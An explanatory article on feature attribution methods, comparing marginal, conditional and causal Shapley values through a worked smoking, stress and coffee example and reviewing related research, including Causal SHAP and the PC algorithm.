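# Using causal graphs to correct spurious feature attributions: the PC algorithm, Causal SHAP and their limits

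## How a feature that causes nothing receives credit for a prediction

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a model and one case, such as a patient, they assign each input (or *feature*) a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly earned payout among the players.

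Such scores don't necessarily show what causes an outcome. Coffee may stand near the top of the list for a patient's predicted lung-cancer risk only because smokers drink more of it, in which case giving it up would not lower the risk. Coffee is then a *merely correlated feature*, one that is associated with the outcome but does not cause it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes association from causal effect, which is the change that an outside intervention would produce. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that the data satisfy even more rarely.

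One proposed remedy is to learn from the data which variables cause which, draw the result as a graph, and use the graph to remove credit from features that have no causal path to the outcome. The graph is usually learned with the PC algorithm, which infers it from statistical tests. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this algorithm with SHAP and is the central example of the approach. Undeserved credit can arise in at least three ways, and how much a graph can help depends on which one is responsible. Correcting one can leave another in place or even cause it.

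### Shapley values and the value function

Let the features arrive one after another, and note each time how much the prediction changes. The change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages it over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

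Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ ranges over the sets of features, or *coalitions*, that exclude feature $i$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ is added first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions that can precede it when it is added second, and 1/3 when it is added last.

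The Shapley formula is respected because of a uniqueness theorem, which shows that no other way of dividing the payout meets four conditions. Rozenfeld (2024) lists them in their usual form in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*: the scores add up to the whole payout; a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero; two players who add the same to every coalition get the same score; and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games.

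But the theorem takes $v$ as given. This *value function* assigns a value to the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. In an ordinary cooperative game, $v$ comes with the game, because one can look up what a partial team earns. A model with three inputs cannot run on two, so someone has to choose how to fill in the missing features. Two methods are the most common.

*Marginal Shapley values* fill the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignore the known ones:

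$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

*Conditional Shapley values* fill them from their distribution among cases that share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In both formulas, $f$ is the model, $x_S$ the known feature values for the case, and $\bar S$ the set of unknown features. Suppose we know only that a patient drinks a lot of coffee. The marginal rule averages the model's output over the smoking and stress levels of everyone in the data, while the conditional rule averages only over those of other heavy coffee drinkers. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. Such choices have large effects in practice. Krishna and colleagues, cited in the survey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same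 prediction.

### Smoking, stress, coffee and the arrows between them

Ng and colleagues try out their method on a synthetic data set small enough to follow by hand. Smoking and stress are independent of each other, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Two equations produce everything else:

$$\text{risk}=2\cdot\text{smoking}+1.2\cdot\text{stress}+\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$$

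$$\text{coffee}=2\cdot\text{smoking}+\text{stress}+\varepsilon_{\text{coffee}}$$

The noise in coffee has variance 1, the noise in risk a standard deviation of 3. (The notation $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ in the paper leaves open whether 3 is a standard deviation or a variance; here and for smoking and stress the second parameter counts as a standard deviation.)

Coffee does not appear in the equation for risk, but the two are correlated because smoking and stress raise both. Their covariance is $2\cdot 2\cdot 4+1\cdot 1.2\cdot 4=20.8$, and their variances are 21 for coffee and 30.76 for risk, so their correlation is $20.8/\sqrt{21\cdot 30.76}$, or about 0.82. (If 3 were the variance of the noise rather than its standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.91.) Smoking's correlation with risk is only 0.72, and stress's is 0.43. Coffee is therefore the best single predictor of risk, although it is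 the only one of the three features that does not affect it.

A *causal graph* represents this situation with a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly causes B. It is called a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG, because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In the example, smoking and stress each have one arrow to risk and another to coffee.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) summarizes how to read statistical associations off a causal graph, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association can pass along a path of arrows whichever way they point, but whether it does depends on the kinds of variables on the path.

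In a *chain*, A → B → C, A and C are associated through B. The same paper by Ng and colleagues has a second data set in which diet affects body-mass index, which affects cardiovascular risk. Diet and risk are correlated in that data set, but not among people with the same body-mass index. A *confounder* is a common cause, such as B in A ← B → C. It also creates an association between A and C, which disappears when B is held fixed. Smoking and stress are both confounders of coffee and risk.

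A *collider* is a common effect, A → B ← C. It creates an association between A and C only when it is held fixed. Coffee drinking is a collider between smoking and stress, which have a correlation of zero in the whole population. Among people who drink the same amount of coffee, the correlation is about −0.87, because a person who drinks that much without being stressed probably smokes.

*D-separation* combines these rules. A set $Z$ of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $Z$, or a collider that is not in $Z$ and has no descendants in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$. Two paths connect coffee and risk, one through smoking and one through stress. Holding smoking fixed blocks only the first path and leaves a correlation of 0.56. Holding stress fixed as well reduces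 the correlation to zero.

The *do-operator*, as in do(coffee = 19), means that somebody sets coffee to 19 from outside. This cuts coffee off from its usual causes, so we delete every arrow into it from the graph. In the example, average coffee consumption is 15 units and average risk is 16. Among people observed to drink 19 units, expected risk is 19.96. If we make people drink 19 units, expected risk stays at 16, because their smoking and stress don't change. Smoking has no incoming arrows, so expected risk is 20 both among people who smoke 7 units and when we set smoking to 7.

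### The same prediction under two value functions

Now take a model that has got everything right. Model A predicts 2·smoking + 1.2·stress, which is the true equation for risk without its noise, and it has no coffee term. The person to explain smokes 7 units, has a stress level of 5 and drinks 19 units of coffee. Model A predicts 20 for this person against an average of 16, so there are 4 points to divide. These are the values of all eight coalitions:

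| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 |
| smoking | 20 | 20 |
| stress | 16 | 16 |
| coffee | 16 | 19.96 |
| smoking, stress | 20 | 20 |
| smoking, coffee | 20 | 20 |
| stress, coffee | 16 | 19.76 |
| all three | 20 | 20 |

In the marginal column, smoking has a Shapley value of 2·(7 − 5) = 4. Stress has a value of 0 because it is exactly average, and coffee has a value of 0 because it never enters the calculation. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models with independent features gives the same results by multiplying each weight by the feature's value minus its mean.

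In the conditional column, coffee becomes informative. This person drinks 4 units more than average, and each extra unit goes with 20.8/21 extra points of predicted risk, so knowing coffee alone raises the prediction from 16 to 19.96. When stress is also known, subtracting its 5 units from the 19 of coffee leaves 14 for twice the smoking level plus noise, where the average is 10. Multiplying the surplus of 4 by 16/17 to allow for the noise gives a smoking term of 13.76, and adding the stress term of 6 gives a prediction of 19.76. Once smoking is known, coffee can still provide information about stress, but for this person the remainder is exactly average, so the prediction stays at 20.

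Averaging over the six orders gives conditional Shapley values of 2.08 for smoking, −0.03 for stress and 1.95 for coffee. Coffee comes first in two of the orders and adds 3.96 each time. It adds 3.76 in the order stress, coffee, smoking, and nothing in the three orders where it comes after smoking. These six contributions average 1.95, so coffee receives almost half of the credit even though model A does not use it and it has no effect on risk.

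The small negative score for stress also comes from a single order, in which coffee is revealed first, then stress, then smoking. A coffee value of 19 raises the expected stress level to 5.76 and the expected smoking level to 6.52. Learning that stress is actually 5 lowers the expected prediction by 0.91 points through stress, but raises it by 0.72 through smoking, because more of the coffee is now attributed to smoking. Stress therefore loses 0.20 in that order and 0.03 on average across all orders.

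This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove the general point with a simpler example. Two binary features always have the same value, each value half the time, and the model returns the first feature. When both features are 1, the prediction exceeds the average by 1/2. Conditional Shapley values give 1/4 to each feature, although the model does not use the second, while marginal Shapley values give the second feature zero. Rozenfeld shows the same effect in a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is $\rho$. A feature whose own coefficient is zero still receives $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the other feature and $x$ is the value of the unused one, so the undeserved credit is proportional to the correlation.

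Giving coffee credit does not violate the condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, as both papers explain. The condition applies to the value function $v$, and under the conditional rule, adding coffee to the empty coalition raises its value by 3.96. The Shapley formula divides whatever $v$ contains, including any value that comes from a correlation.

### Why SHAP assumes independent features

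The SHAP package would normally have returned 4, 0 and 0 for the last calculation, because its default settings differ from the theory. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional expectation. They then offer an optional simplification, which assumes that the features are independent and replaces the conditional expectation with the marginal one. A second optional simplification assumes that the model is linear.

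The reason is computational. The conditional version requires an estimate of how the missing features are distributed given the known ones for every coalition in the formula, and 30 features form more than a billion coalitions. The marginal version avoids these estimates by taking the missing values directly from rows of the data. It still has the billion coalitions, so Lundberg and Lee sample them.

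The SHAP software still uses this approach. For linear models, its documentation derives the formula "coefficient times distance from the mean" by assuming independence. For decision-tree models, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the algorithm ignores the joint distribution of the data by default whenever the user supplies a reference data set. SHAP's tree explainer can also work without one, using the number of training samples that went down each branch. Users of linear models can choose the conditional version. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes how it computes conditional expectations under a multivariate normal distribution, the calculation behind the right-hand column of the table above.

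Janzing and colleagues think the marginal expectation is better than the quantity it approximates. They distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into a program to represent it. Whatever the causal relations among smoking, stress and coffee, the numbers entered cause the program's output. To find the effect of one input, we set it and leave the others as they were, and the expected output under that intervention is exactly the marginal expectation. On this view, the marginal rule does not need an independence assumption to justify it. This is also why the marginal version is often called "interventional SHAP". The name can mislead, since the intervention is on the program's inputs and the method requires no knowledge of how coffee affects the lungs.

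The marginal rule also has a drawback, because it evaluates the model on combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of drivers under sixteen with a licence. In the running example, smoking at 7 and stress at 5 lead to about 19 units of coffee, with a standard deviation of 1, so filling in the average of 15 puts coffee four standard deviations below its expected value. This is harmless for model A because coffee does not affect its output. A flexible model that does use coffee would have to extrapolate to a region where it has no training data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is preferable in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

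### Three routes to spurious credit

Coffee's 1.95 points came entirely from the value function. Model A does not use coffee, but the conditional rule gave coffee some of smoking's credit because the two are correlated. This is easy to recognise, at least in principle, by changing the coffee input while holding the others fixed. If the output never changes but coffee has a score, the score comes from the rule for filling in missing features. The marginal rule removes this credit completely, without a causal graph or an algorithm to learn one.

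Unlike Model A, which was an ideal case, a model trained on finite data may well put some of its weight on coffee, the merely correlated feature. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, illustrates the problem. It simulates a company that wants to know which customers will renew a subscription, and trains XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, on eight features. The true effects are known because the data are simulated. The amount the company spends on advertising to a customer has no effect on renewal, yet SHAP ranks it among the three most important features, with a positive influence.

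Advertising receives credit because it is redundant with features that do affect renewal. In the simulation, it depends on how much the customer uses the product and how recent the last upgrade is, so one column carries information about two real causes, much as coffee does for smoking and stress. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it tends to use one column where that column can replace several. This is good for prediction, because a forecast that relies on advertising is as good as any other as long as customers keep behaving as they did.

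SHAP also gets two other features in the simulation wrong because an unmeasured confounder, how much the customer needs the product, affects both them and renewal. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts are less likely to. SHAP shows a positive effect for bug reports and a negative one for discounts. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, encountering one has a negative effect, and discounts have a small positive effect. SHAP is about right only for the state of the regional economy, which is independent of the other features and of anything unmeasured.

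"Be Careful When Interpreting Predictive Models in Search of Causal Insights" warns that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal!" It distinguishes *prediction tasks*, where a stable correlation is enough, from *causal tasks*, where someone plans to change a feature and wants to know the effect. An engineering manager who read the scores for bug reports as causal would conclude that adding bugs helps keep customers.

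Changing the value function from conditional to marginal does not remove this kind of credit, because the model does rely on advertising and the marginal scores correctly reflect that. The planner needs an estimate of the effect itself. Dillon and colleagues estimate the effect of advertising with double machine learning. They predict advertising and renewal separately from advertising's possible confounders, then test whether the unexplained parts of the two are associated. They find no significant association (p = 0.85). The adjustment works for advertising because the data include all of its confounders, but it would fail for bug reports and discounts, which have confounders missing from the data.

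The lung-cancer experiment of Ng and colleagues probably belongs here as well. For a model trained on their simulated data, Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of the method, gives coffee a score of 1.95, and they put this down to its failure to tell correlation from causation and, more broadly, to SHAP's assumption that features are independent. But the same paper counts Kernel SHAP among the implementations that fill in features as if they were independent. Under that rule a feature can get a score other than zero, apart from sampling error, only if the model's output changes with it. Independence by itself would have given coffee nothing, as it does with model A. So the trained model must have used coffee. (That the score agrees to two decimals with the conditional value worked out above is an accident: the model is a different one, and so is the division of credit between smoking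 and stress.)

Conditioning on a collider creates credit of yet another sort, for features that do not even correlate with the outcome. To see it in the same data, turn the question around. A clinic wants to estimate how much its patients smoke and has recorded only coffee and stress. Stress neither causes smoking nor correlates with it. Still, the best possible predictor is

$$5+\tfrac{8}{17}\,(\text{coffee}-\text{stress}-10),$$

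which counts stress against smoking: the more of the coffee stress can explain, the less is left for smoking to explain. Take a patient with an average coffee consumption of 15 and a high stress level of 9. The predictor puts smoking at 3.12, which is 1.88 below average. Marginal Shapley values lay all of this on stress and none on coffee. Conditional ones give −0.94 to each. Under either rule it looks as if stress kept people from smoking.

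Martin and Haufe built their method to deal with this mechanism, which in one of their examples makes a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. Statisticians use the term *suppressor* for a feature of this kind, which carries no information about the outcome on its own but helps remove noise from another feature. Removing stress from the model would raise the clinic's error variance from 0.24 to 0.95, so Martin and Haufe keep it. When they score it, they set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. An intervention deletes the arrows into a variable, so the variable is no longer a collider on any path, and holding it fixed cannot open a path.

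Choosing which variables to hold fixed requires knowing the graph, including the directions of its arrows. Holding more variables fixed corrected the problem in the advertising example, but holding coffee fixed produced the false association in the stress example. One should adjust for a confounder but not for a collider, and the directions of the arrows determine which of these a variable is. Martin and Haufe stress that observations alone do not in general reveal those directions.

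## Deciding what the attribution should explain: the model or the world

A feature's credit can be spurious in two senses. The model may not use the feature, so the score misdescribes the model. Or the feature may have no effect on the outcome in the world, even if the model uses it, so the score misleads anyone who reads it causally. The 1.95 points that the conditional rule gave to coffee under model A were spurious in both senses. When a score is spurious in only one sense, a correction that helps one reader makes the explanation wrong for another. Analysts therefore need to decide what the scores should explain before they choose a value function or run an algorithm that learns a graph.

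### A model that does use coffee

Model B makes its predictions with a different formula:

$$f_B=\text{smoking}+0.7\cdot\text{stress}+0.5\cdot\text{coffee}$$

If we replace coffee with its own equation, this becomes 2·smoking + 1.2·stress + 0.5·ε<sub>coffee</sub>, which is model A plus half of the coffee noise. The two predictions typically differ by about half a point, while the noise in risk has a standard deviation of 3. Model A accounts for 70.7 percent of the variance in risk and model B for 69.9 percent, a gap too small to detect reliably with a few hundred test patients. Training can easily produce a model like B. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 5.44 for model A and 1.74 for model B, so even a light penalty is enough to favour B over A.

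The example person's 19 units of coffee are exactly the amount expected from a smoking level of 7 and a stress level of 5, so both models predict 20. The marginal Shapley values for smoking, stress and coffee are 4, 0 and 0 for model A, and 2, 0 and 2 for model B.

An auditor who wants to know what moves the model's output needs to see those 2 points for coffee. Entering 0 instead of 19 for coffee lowers model B's output from 20 to 10.5, so a patient could nearly halve the predicted risk by lying. A doctor who took the same 2 points as a reason to advise against coffee would be wrong, because expected risk stays at 20 however much coffee the patient drinks. The doctor would also underestimate the effect of smoking. Reducing smoking from 7 to 0 lowers expected risk by 14 points, but changing only the smoking entry lowers model B's output by 7. The other 7 points come through the coffee entry,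 which would also fall if the patient really stopped smoking.

So the auditor needs a score of 2 for coffee, and the doctor needs a score of 0. Causal SHAP scales each feature's score by its estimated effect on the outcome, so it gives coffee a 0 here if its graph is right. An auditor who relied on that score would miss model B's dependence on coffee.

### Setting the inputs or respecting their dependence

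Janzing and colleagues still make the best argument for marginal values. They argue that we can set a program's inputs independently, even if the quantities they represent are related, so marginal values give the causal explanation of the model. When we fix some inputs, the others stay correlated with one another and lose only their link with the fixed ones. They conclude that estimating the conditional expectation more accurately would make SHAP worse.

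They had in mind Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, which extended Kernel SHAP to correlated features. Its starting requirement is that the value function $v(S)$ should resemble the model's output for this person when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation does this best, because no other guess has a smaller expected squared error. If we know only a patient's coffee consumption, the conditional guess of model A's output is typically off by 1.1 points, while the marginal rule gives 16 for everyone and is typically off by 4.7. Aas and colleagues add that independent features are very rare in observational data, and that ignoring the dependence can produce badly wrong explanations even for a linear model.

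Respecting the dependence between features also avoids evaluating the model on combinations of values that never occur. This matters particularly to auditors, because a developer can hide a bias from the explanation by building a model that behaves one way on real cases and another way on the artificial ones that the marginal rule creates. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) point to earlier work on such models in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*.

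Both sides report experiments, but each assumes its own definition of a correct attribution. Janzing and colleagues use linear models and take the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the mean. Marginal values come closer to this product than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data with 10,299 records, but the product is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues measure accuracy as closeness to the "true Shapley values", which they define through the conditional expectation. The experiments therefore test how well software computes a given quantity and can't settle which quantity to compute.

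The dispute has continued since both papers, and the terminology makes it harder to follow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". It cites Aas and colleagues for the interventional approach, although they argue against that approach.

### Two applications with different answers

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes choosing between the two rules case by case, and tests them on loans and on genes. For the loans, Chen and his co-authors trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

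This result was close to certain in advance, because in a linear model the marginal value equals the change that the replacement brings about. Still, it fits the situation of a rejected applicant who faces the same model again. (It fits less well if the applicant cannot change one circumstance without changing others.)

For the gene test, the researchers took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, however many top-ranked genes were counted.

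This test is the more informative of the two because it measures success against a standard outside the model. The conditional rule did better because it gives credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso, spreads weight over correlated features by itself, and its marginal values recovered the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values did. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours.

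Passing credit to a feature the model doesn't use helps when the model has dropped a true cause, but misleads when the model has rightly left out a feature that is merely correlated with the outcome, such as coffee in model A. The conditional values for the example person are nearly the same for model A (2.08, −0.03 and 1.95) and model B (2.03, −0.03 and 2.00), so a doctor would get the wrong answer about coffee from either. "True to the data" thus means true to the associations in the data. Martin and Haufe find it implausible that any method using only observational information could remove collider bias.

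Conditional values can still be useful to an auditor. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes another experiment, in which a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not use body-mass index, but the conditional rule gave that feature credit because it was correlated with the others. Similarly, if a lender has removed a protected characteristic such as ethnicity from its model, conditional values can reveal that other inputs act as proxies for it. The paper concedes that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

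Michiels and colleagues illustrate the conflict by applying the same model, which returns its first feature and ignores the second, in two settings. In a court, the first feature is whether a convict is a repeat offender, the second is race, and the output predicts reoffending. They argue that race should get no credit, since the model does not use it. In a hospital, the features are a high heart rate and obesity, and the output predicts a heart attack. Here obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. The court example is less clear-cut, since the convict may well want to know whether the criminal record acts as a proxy for race.

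They report both answers by splitting each conditional value into a part that comes from entering the feature into the model and a part that comes from what the feature reveals about features still unknown. All of coffee's 1.95 points in model A come from what it reveals, while its 2.00 points in model B divide evenly between the two parts. The split keeps readers from mistaking a correlation for something the model uses. But it does not show whether obesity raises the heart rate, which the hospital example depends on. The scores would be the same if heart rate affected obesity instead, or if some third factor caused both. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but they use associations because causal knowledge is often missing.

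### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build that knowledge into the value function:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The unknown features now come from the distribution they would have if somebody set the known ones to their values in the real world. The effects of a known feature respond to the intervention and its causes do not. For model B and the example person, the three value functions give:

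| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ | Causal $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| smoking | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| stress | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| coffee | 18 | 20.06 | 18 |
| smoking, stress | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| smoking, coffee | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| stress, coffee | 18 | 19.88 | 18 |
| all three | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Setting smoking to 7 raises expected coffee consumption from 15 to 19, so the causal column has 20 in the second row, the same as the conditional column. Setting coffee to 19 leaves smoking and stress at their averages, so the causal column has 18 in the fourth row, the same as the marginal column.

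Smoking has a causal Shapley value of 3, because it adds 4 points in the three orders where it comes before coffee and 2 in the three where it comes after, and the value is the average over all orders. Coffee has a value of 1, because it adds 2 points in the orders where it comes before smoking and nothing in the others. Stress has a value of 0.

Heskes and colleagues divide each contribution further. Let $S$ be the features that are already known when feature $i$ arrives, and $R$ those that remain unknown afterwards. The contribution of $i$ is then the sum of a direct effect,

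$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr],$$

and an indirect effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr].$$

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when we enter the feature's actual value and keep the distribution of the remaining features fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when we let that distribution shift in response. Entering 7 for smoking directly adds 2 points to model B's output in every order. It adds 2 more through coffee in the half of the orders where coffee is still unknown. Smoking's score of 3 is therefore 2 direct points plus 1 indirect point. Coffee's single point is all direct. Marginal values contain only direct effects because the marginal rule keeps the distribution of the remaining features fixed.

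Coffee keeps 1 point, even though the graph is correct and has no arrow from coffee to risk. This is because $f$ in the value function is still the model, and making someone drink more coffee raises model B's prediction. For model A, which has no coffee term, the causal values are 4, 0 and 0. Causal Shapley values account for real-world effects among the features, but they still explain the model's output. The doctor's question is about risk itself, so it calls for a value function based on the expected outcome under intervention, as in do-Shapley values, which are 4, 0 and 0 for either model.

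Heskes and colleagues deliberately do not use Janzing's distinction between a property of a person and the number entered for it. They object that marginal values give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, whereas people tend to include such causes in their explanations. They also cite norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. These are claims about how people think, and they leave it to future user studies to test whether the new scores serve practitioners better.

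### Four graphs behind the same data

The paper's central example shows how much the explanation depends on the causal graph. Two features have mean zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The model returns $\beta x_2$ and ignores $X_1$. Four different causal structures can produce exactly these data. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by co-author Bucur, tabulates the resulting explanations. In the version below, "direct" means that $X_2$ receives the whole $\beta x_2$ and $X_1$ nothing. "Split" means that $X_1$ receives $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ and $X_2$ the rest.

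| Causal structure | Example | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, $X_1\to X_2$ | season affects temperature; the model predicts bike rentals from temperature | direct | split | split |
| Fork, $X_2\to X_1$ | season affects temperature; the model predicts hotel occupancy from season | direct | split | direct |
| Confounder, $X_1\leftarrow Z\to X_2$ | a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea; the model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea | direct | split | direct |
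| Cycle, $X_1\leftrightarrows X_2$ | obesity and sleep apnoea make each other worse; the model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea | direct | split | split |

In the chain, setting the season changes the expected temperature and therefore the prediction. Season adds $\alpha\beta x_1$ if it is set before the temperature and nothing if it is set after, so its average contribution is $\alpha\beta x_1/2$. In the fork, $X_1$ is the temperature. The model uses only the season, and setting the temperature does not change the season, so temperature receives no attribution. The same reasoning applies to the confounder. In the cycle, each feature influences the other, so setting $X_1$ changes $X_2$, as in the chain.

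The marginal and conditional columns are constant because both rules use only the model and the joint distribution, which are the same in all four rows. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones if hidden common causes account for every correlation among the features, and the conditional ones if mutual influence does. Each standard rule thus gives the causal answer under an extreme assumption about the graph, which its users seldom state.

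Rozenfeld concludes from a similar analysis that the conditional rule is fundamentally unsound, because it treats every correlation as causation in both directions. He prefers the marginal rule and regards its main problem, extrapolation, as a practical one. His criticism is strong if the scores are meant as causal explanations, but weaker if someone is looking for proxies and only wants to know what one feature indicates about the others. Rozenfeld also welcomes attempts to add causal information, even when it rests on assumptions.

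In the chain, causal values also reflect whether a temperature is unusual for the season. Suppose the temperature averages 15 degrees over the year, 17 in October and 5 in December, and the model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. On a 13-degree day in either month, the prediction is 200 below average, and marginal values attribute all 200 to temperature. In October, the causal values are +100 for season and −300 for temperature, because 13 degrees is cold for that month. In December, they are −500 and +300, because 13 degrees is mild.

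Heskes and colleagues found this pattern in real bike rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same for both days, with almost all the credit going to temperature. The causal values split the credit between season and temperature, and the split differed between the two days.

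### Supplying the causal order

Few users could draw a complete graph for their data, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects. For each group, the user also states whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The algorithm goes through the groups in order and draws values for the unknown features given the values in all earlier groups. It also takes account of the known features in the same group, but only if the group's members influence one another. It then runs the model on the completed cases and averages the results. In the bike example, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then all the weather variables.

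For the coffee data, the user would put smoking and stress in the first group and coffee in the second, which gives the scores of 3, 0 and 1. The method cannot detect a mistake in this order. If the user puts coffee first and says that a hidden cause links smoking and stress, the scores for model B become 1.24 for smoking, −0.27 for stress and 3.03 for coffee. Coffee then gets more undeserved credit than under the marginal rule, which uses no graph.

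Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) ran into a milder form of the problem in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, which explains the decisions of a neural network that moves a lever with a robot arm. (They call their method "causal SHAP", a name that Ng and colleagues later used for a different one.) Engineers know how such an arm works, so much of the causal order was easy to provide. But the target angle of the lever also needed a place in the order, although it has no causal connection to any other feature. Remman and colleagues put it first and relied on the algorithm to find that it affected no other feature. The software also could not represent two features that both affect a third but not each other, so they had to let the joint angles influence the opening of the gripper, although the angles may not do so in reality.

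While the arm was pushing the lever, the causal method gave the joint angles higher scores than Kernel SHAP did, and Kernel SHAP gave higher scores to the distance between gripper and lever. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they agree better with human intuition about the arm. But they attribute the higher joint-angle scores to the order they supplied, which puts the joint angles earlier. The result shows that the method carries the user's causal assumptions into the explanation, as intended, but it isn't independent evidence for those assumptions.

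### Removing the feature and retraining

Sometimes the complaint is about the model, not the explanation. If a hospital does not want coffee to influence predicted risk, it can remove that feature and retrain the model. Changing the value function would not help, because model B would still use coffee, whatever its score. With enough data, retraining would produce model A, and the scores for smoking and stress would be 4 and 0. All three rules give these scores because the two remaining features are independent.

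In this example, removing coffee does not make predictions worse, because smoking and stress contain all the information about risk that coffee does. If the hospital had no record of smoking, coffee would be a valuable substitute. The best prediction from stress and coffee has an error variance of 9.94, and removing coffee would raise this to 25.

Jiang (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations in Clinical AI*, used the PC algorithm to decide which features to remove from a model that detects heart disease, using data on 303 patients with 13 features each. Jiang measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A random forest trained on all features reached 0.943 on the test patients, but only 0.835 when limited to the features that PC identified as direct or indirect causes of the disease. When Jiang restored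 seven features that clinical guidelines list as essential, the AUC rose to 0.94. In the paper's text, Jiang gives 0.85 for this version and calls it the best result, which contradicts the paper's own table. All of these figures are rough because there were only about 90 test patients.

The restored features include chest pain and angina during exercise, which are symptoms and so more likely to be effects of heart disease than causes. Treating a symptom may do nothing for the disease, but a diagnostic model should use it. Screening for causes makes more sense if a feature that is only correlated with the outcome might not predict it in another hospital or a later year. Jiang gives this as a reason for the method, but tested it on a random part of the same data set, where such correlations stay the same.

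Removing a feature also doesn't fully remove its information when other features carry it too. A model trained without ethnicity may still reconstruct it from an address, so someone has to check the retrained model for this.

### Matching the question to the value function

Answering questions about changes in the real world requires a causal graph, or at least a causal order, and data sets seldom include one. The last column below gives the example person's scores for smoking, stress and coffee, starting from model B.

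| Question | What to compute | What it requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs move the model's output? | marginal Shapley values | the model and reference data | 2, 0, 2 |
| What do the features reveal about the output, including as proxies? | conditional Shapley values | the joint distribution of the features | 2.03, −0.03, 2.00 |
| How would the output respond if the person's circumstances really changed? | causal Shapley values | a causal graph or order of the features | 3, 0, 1 |
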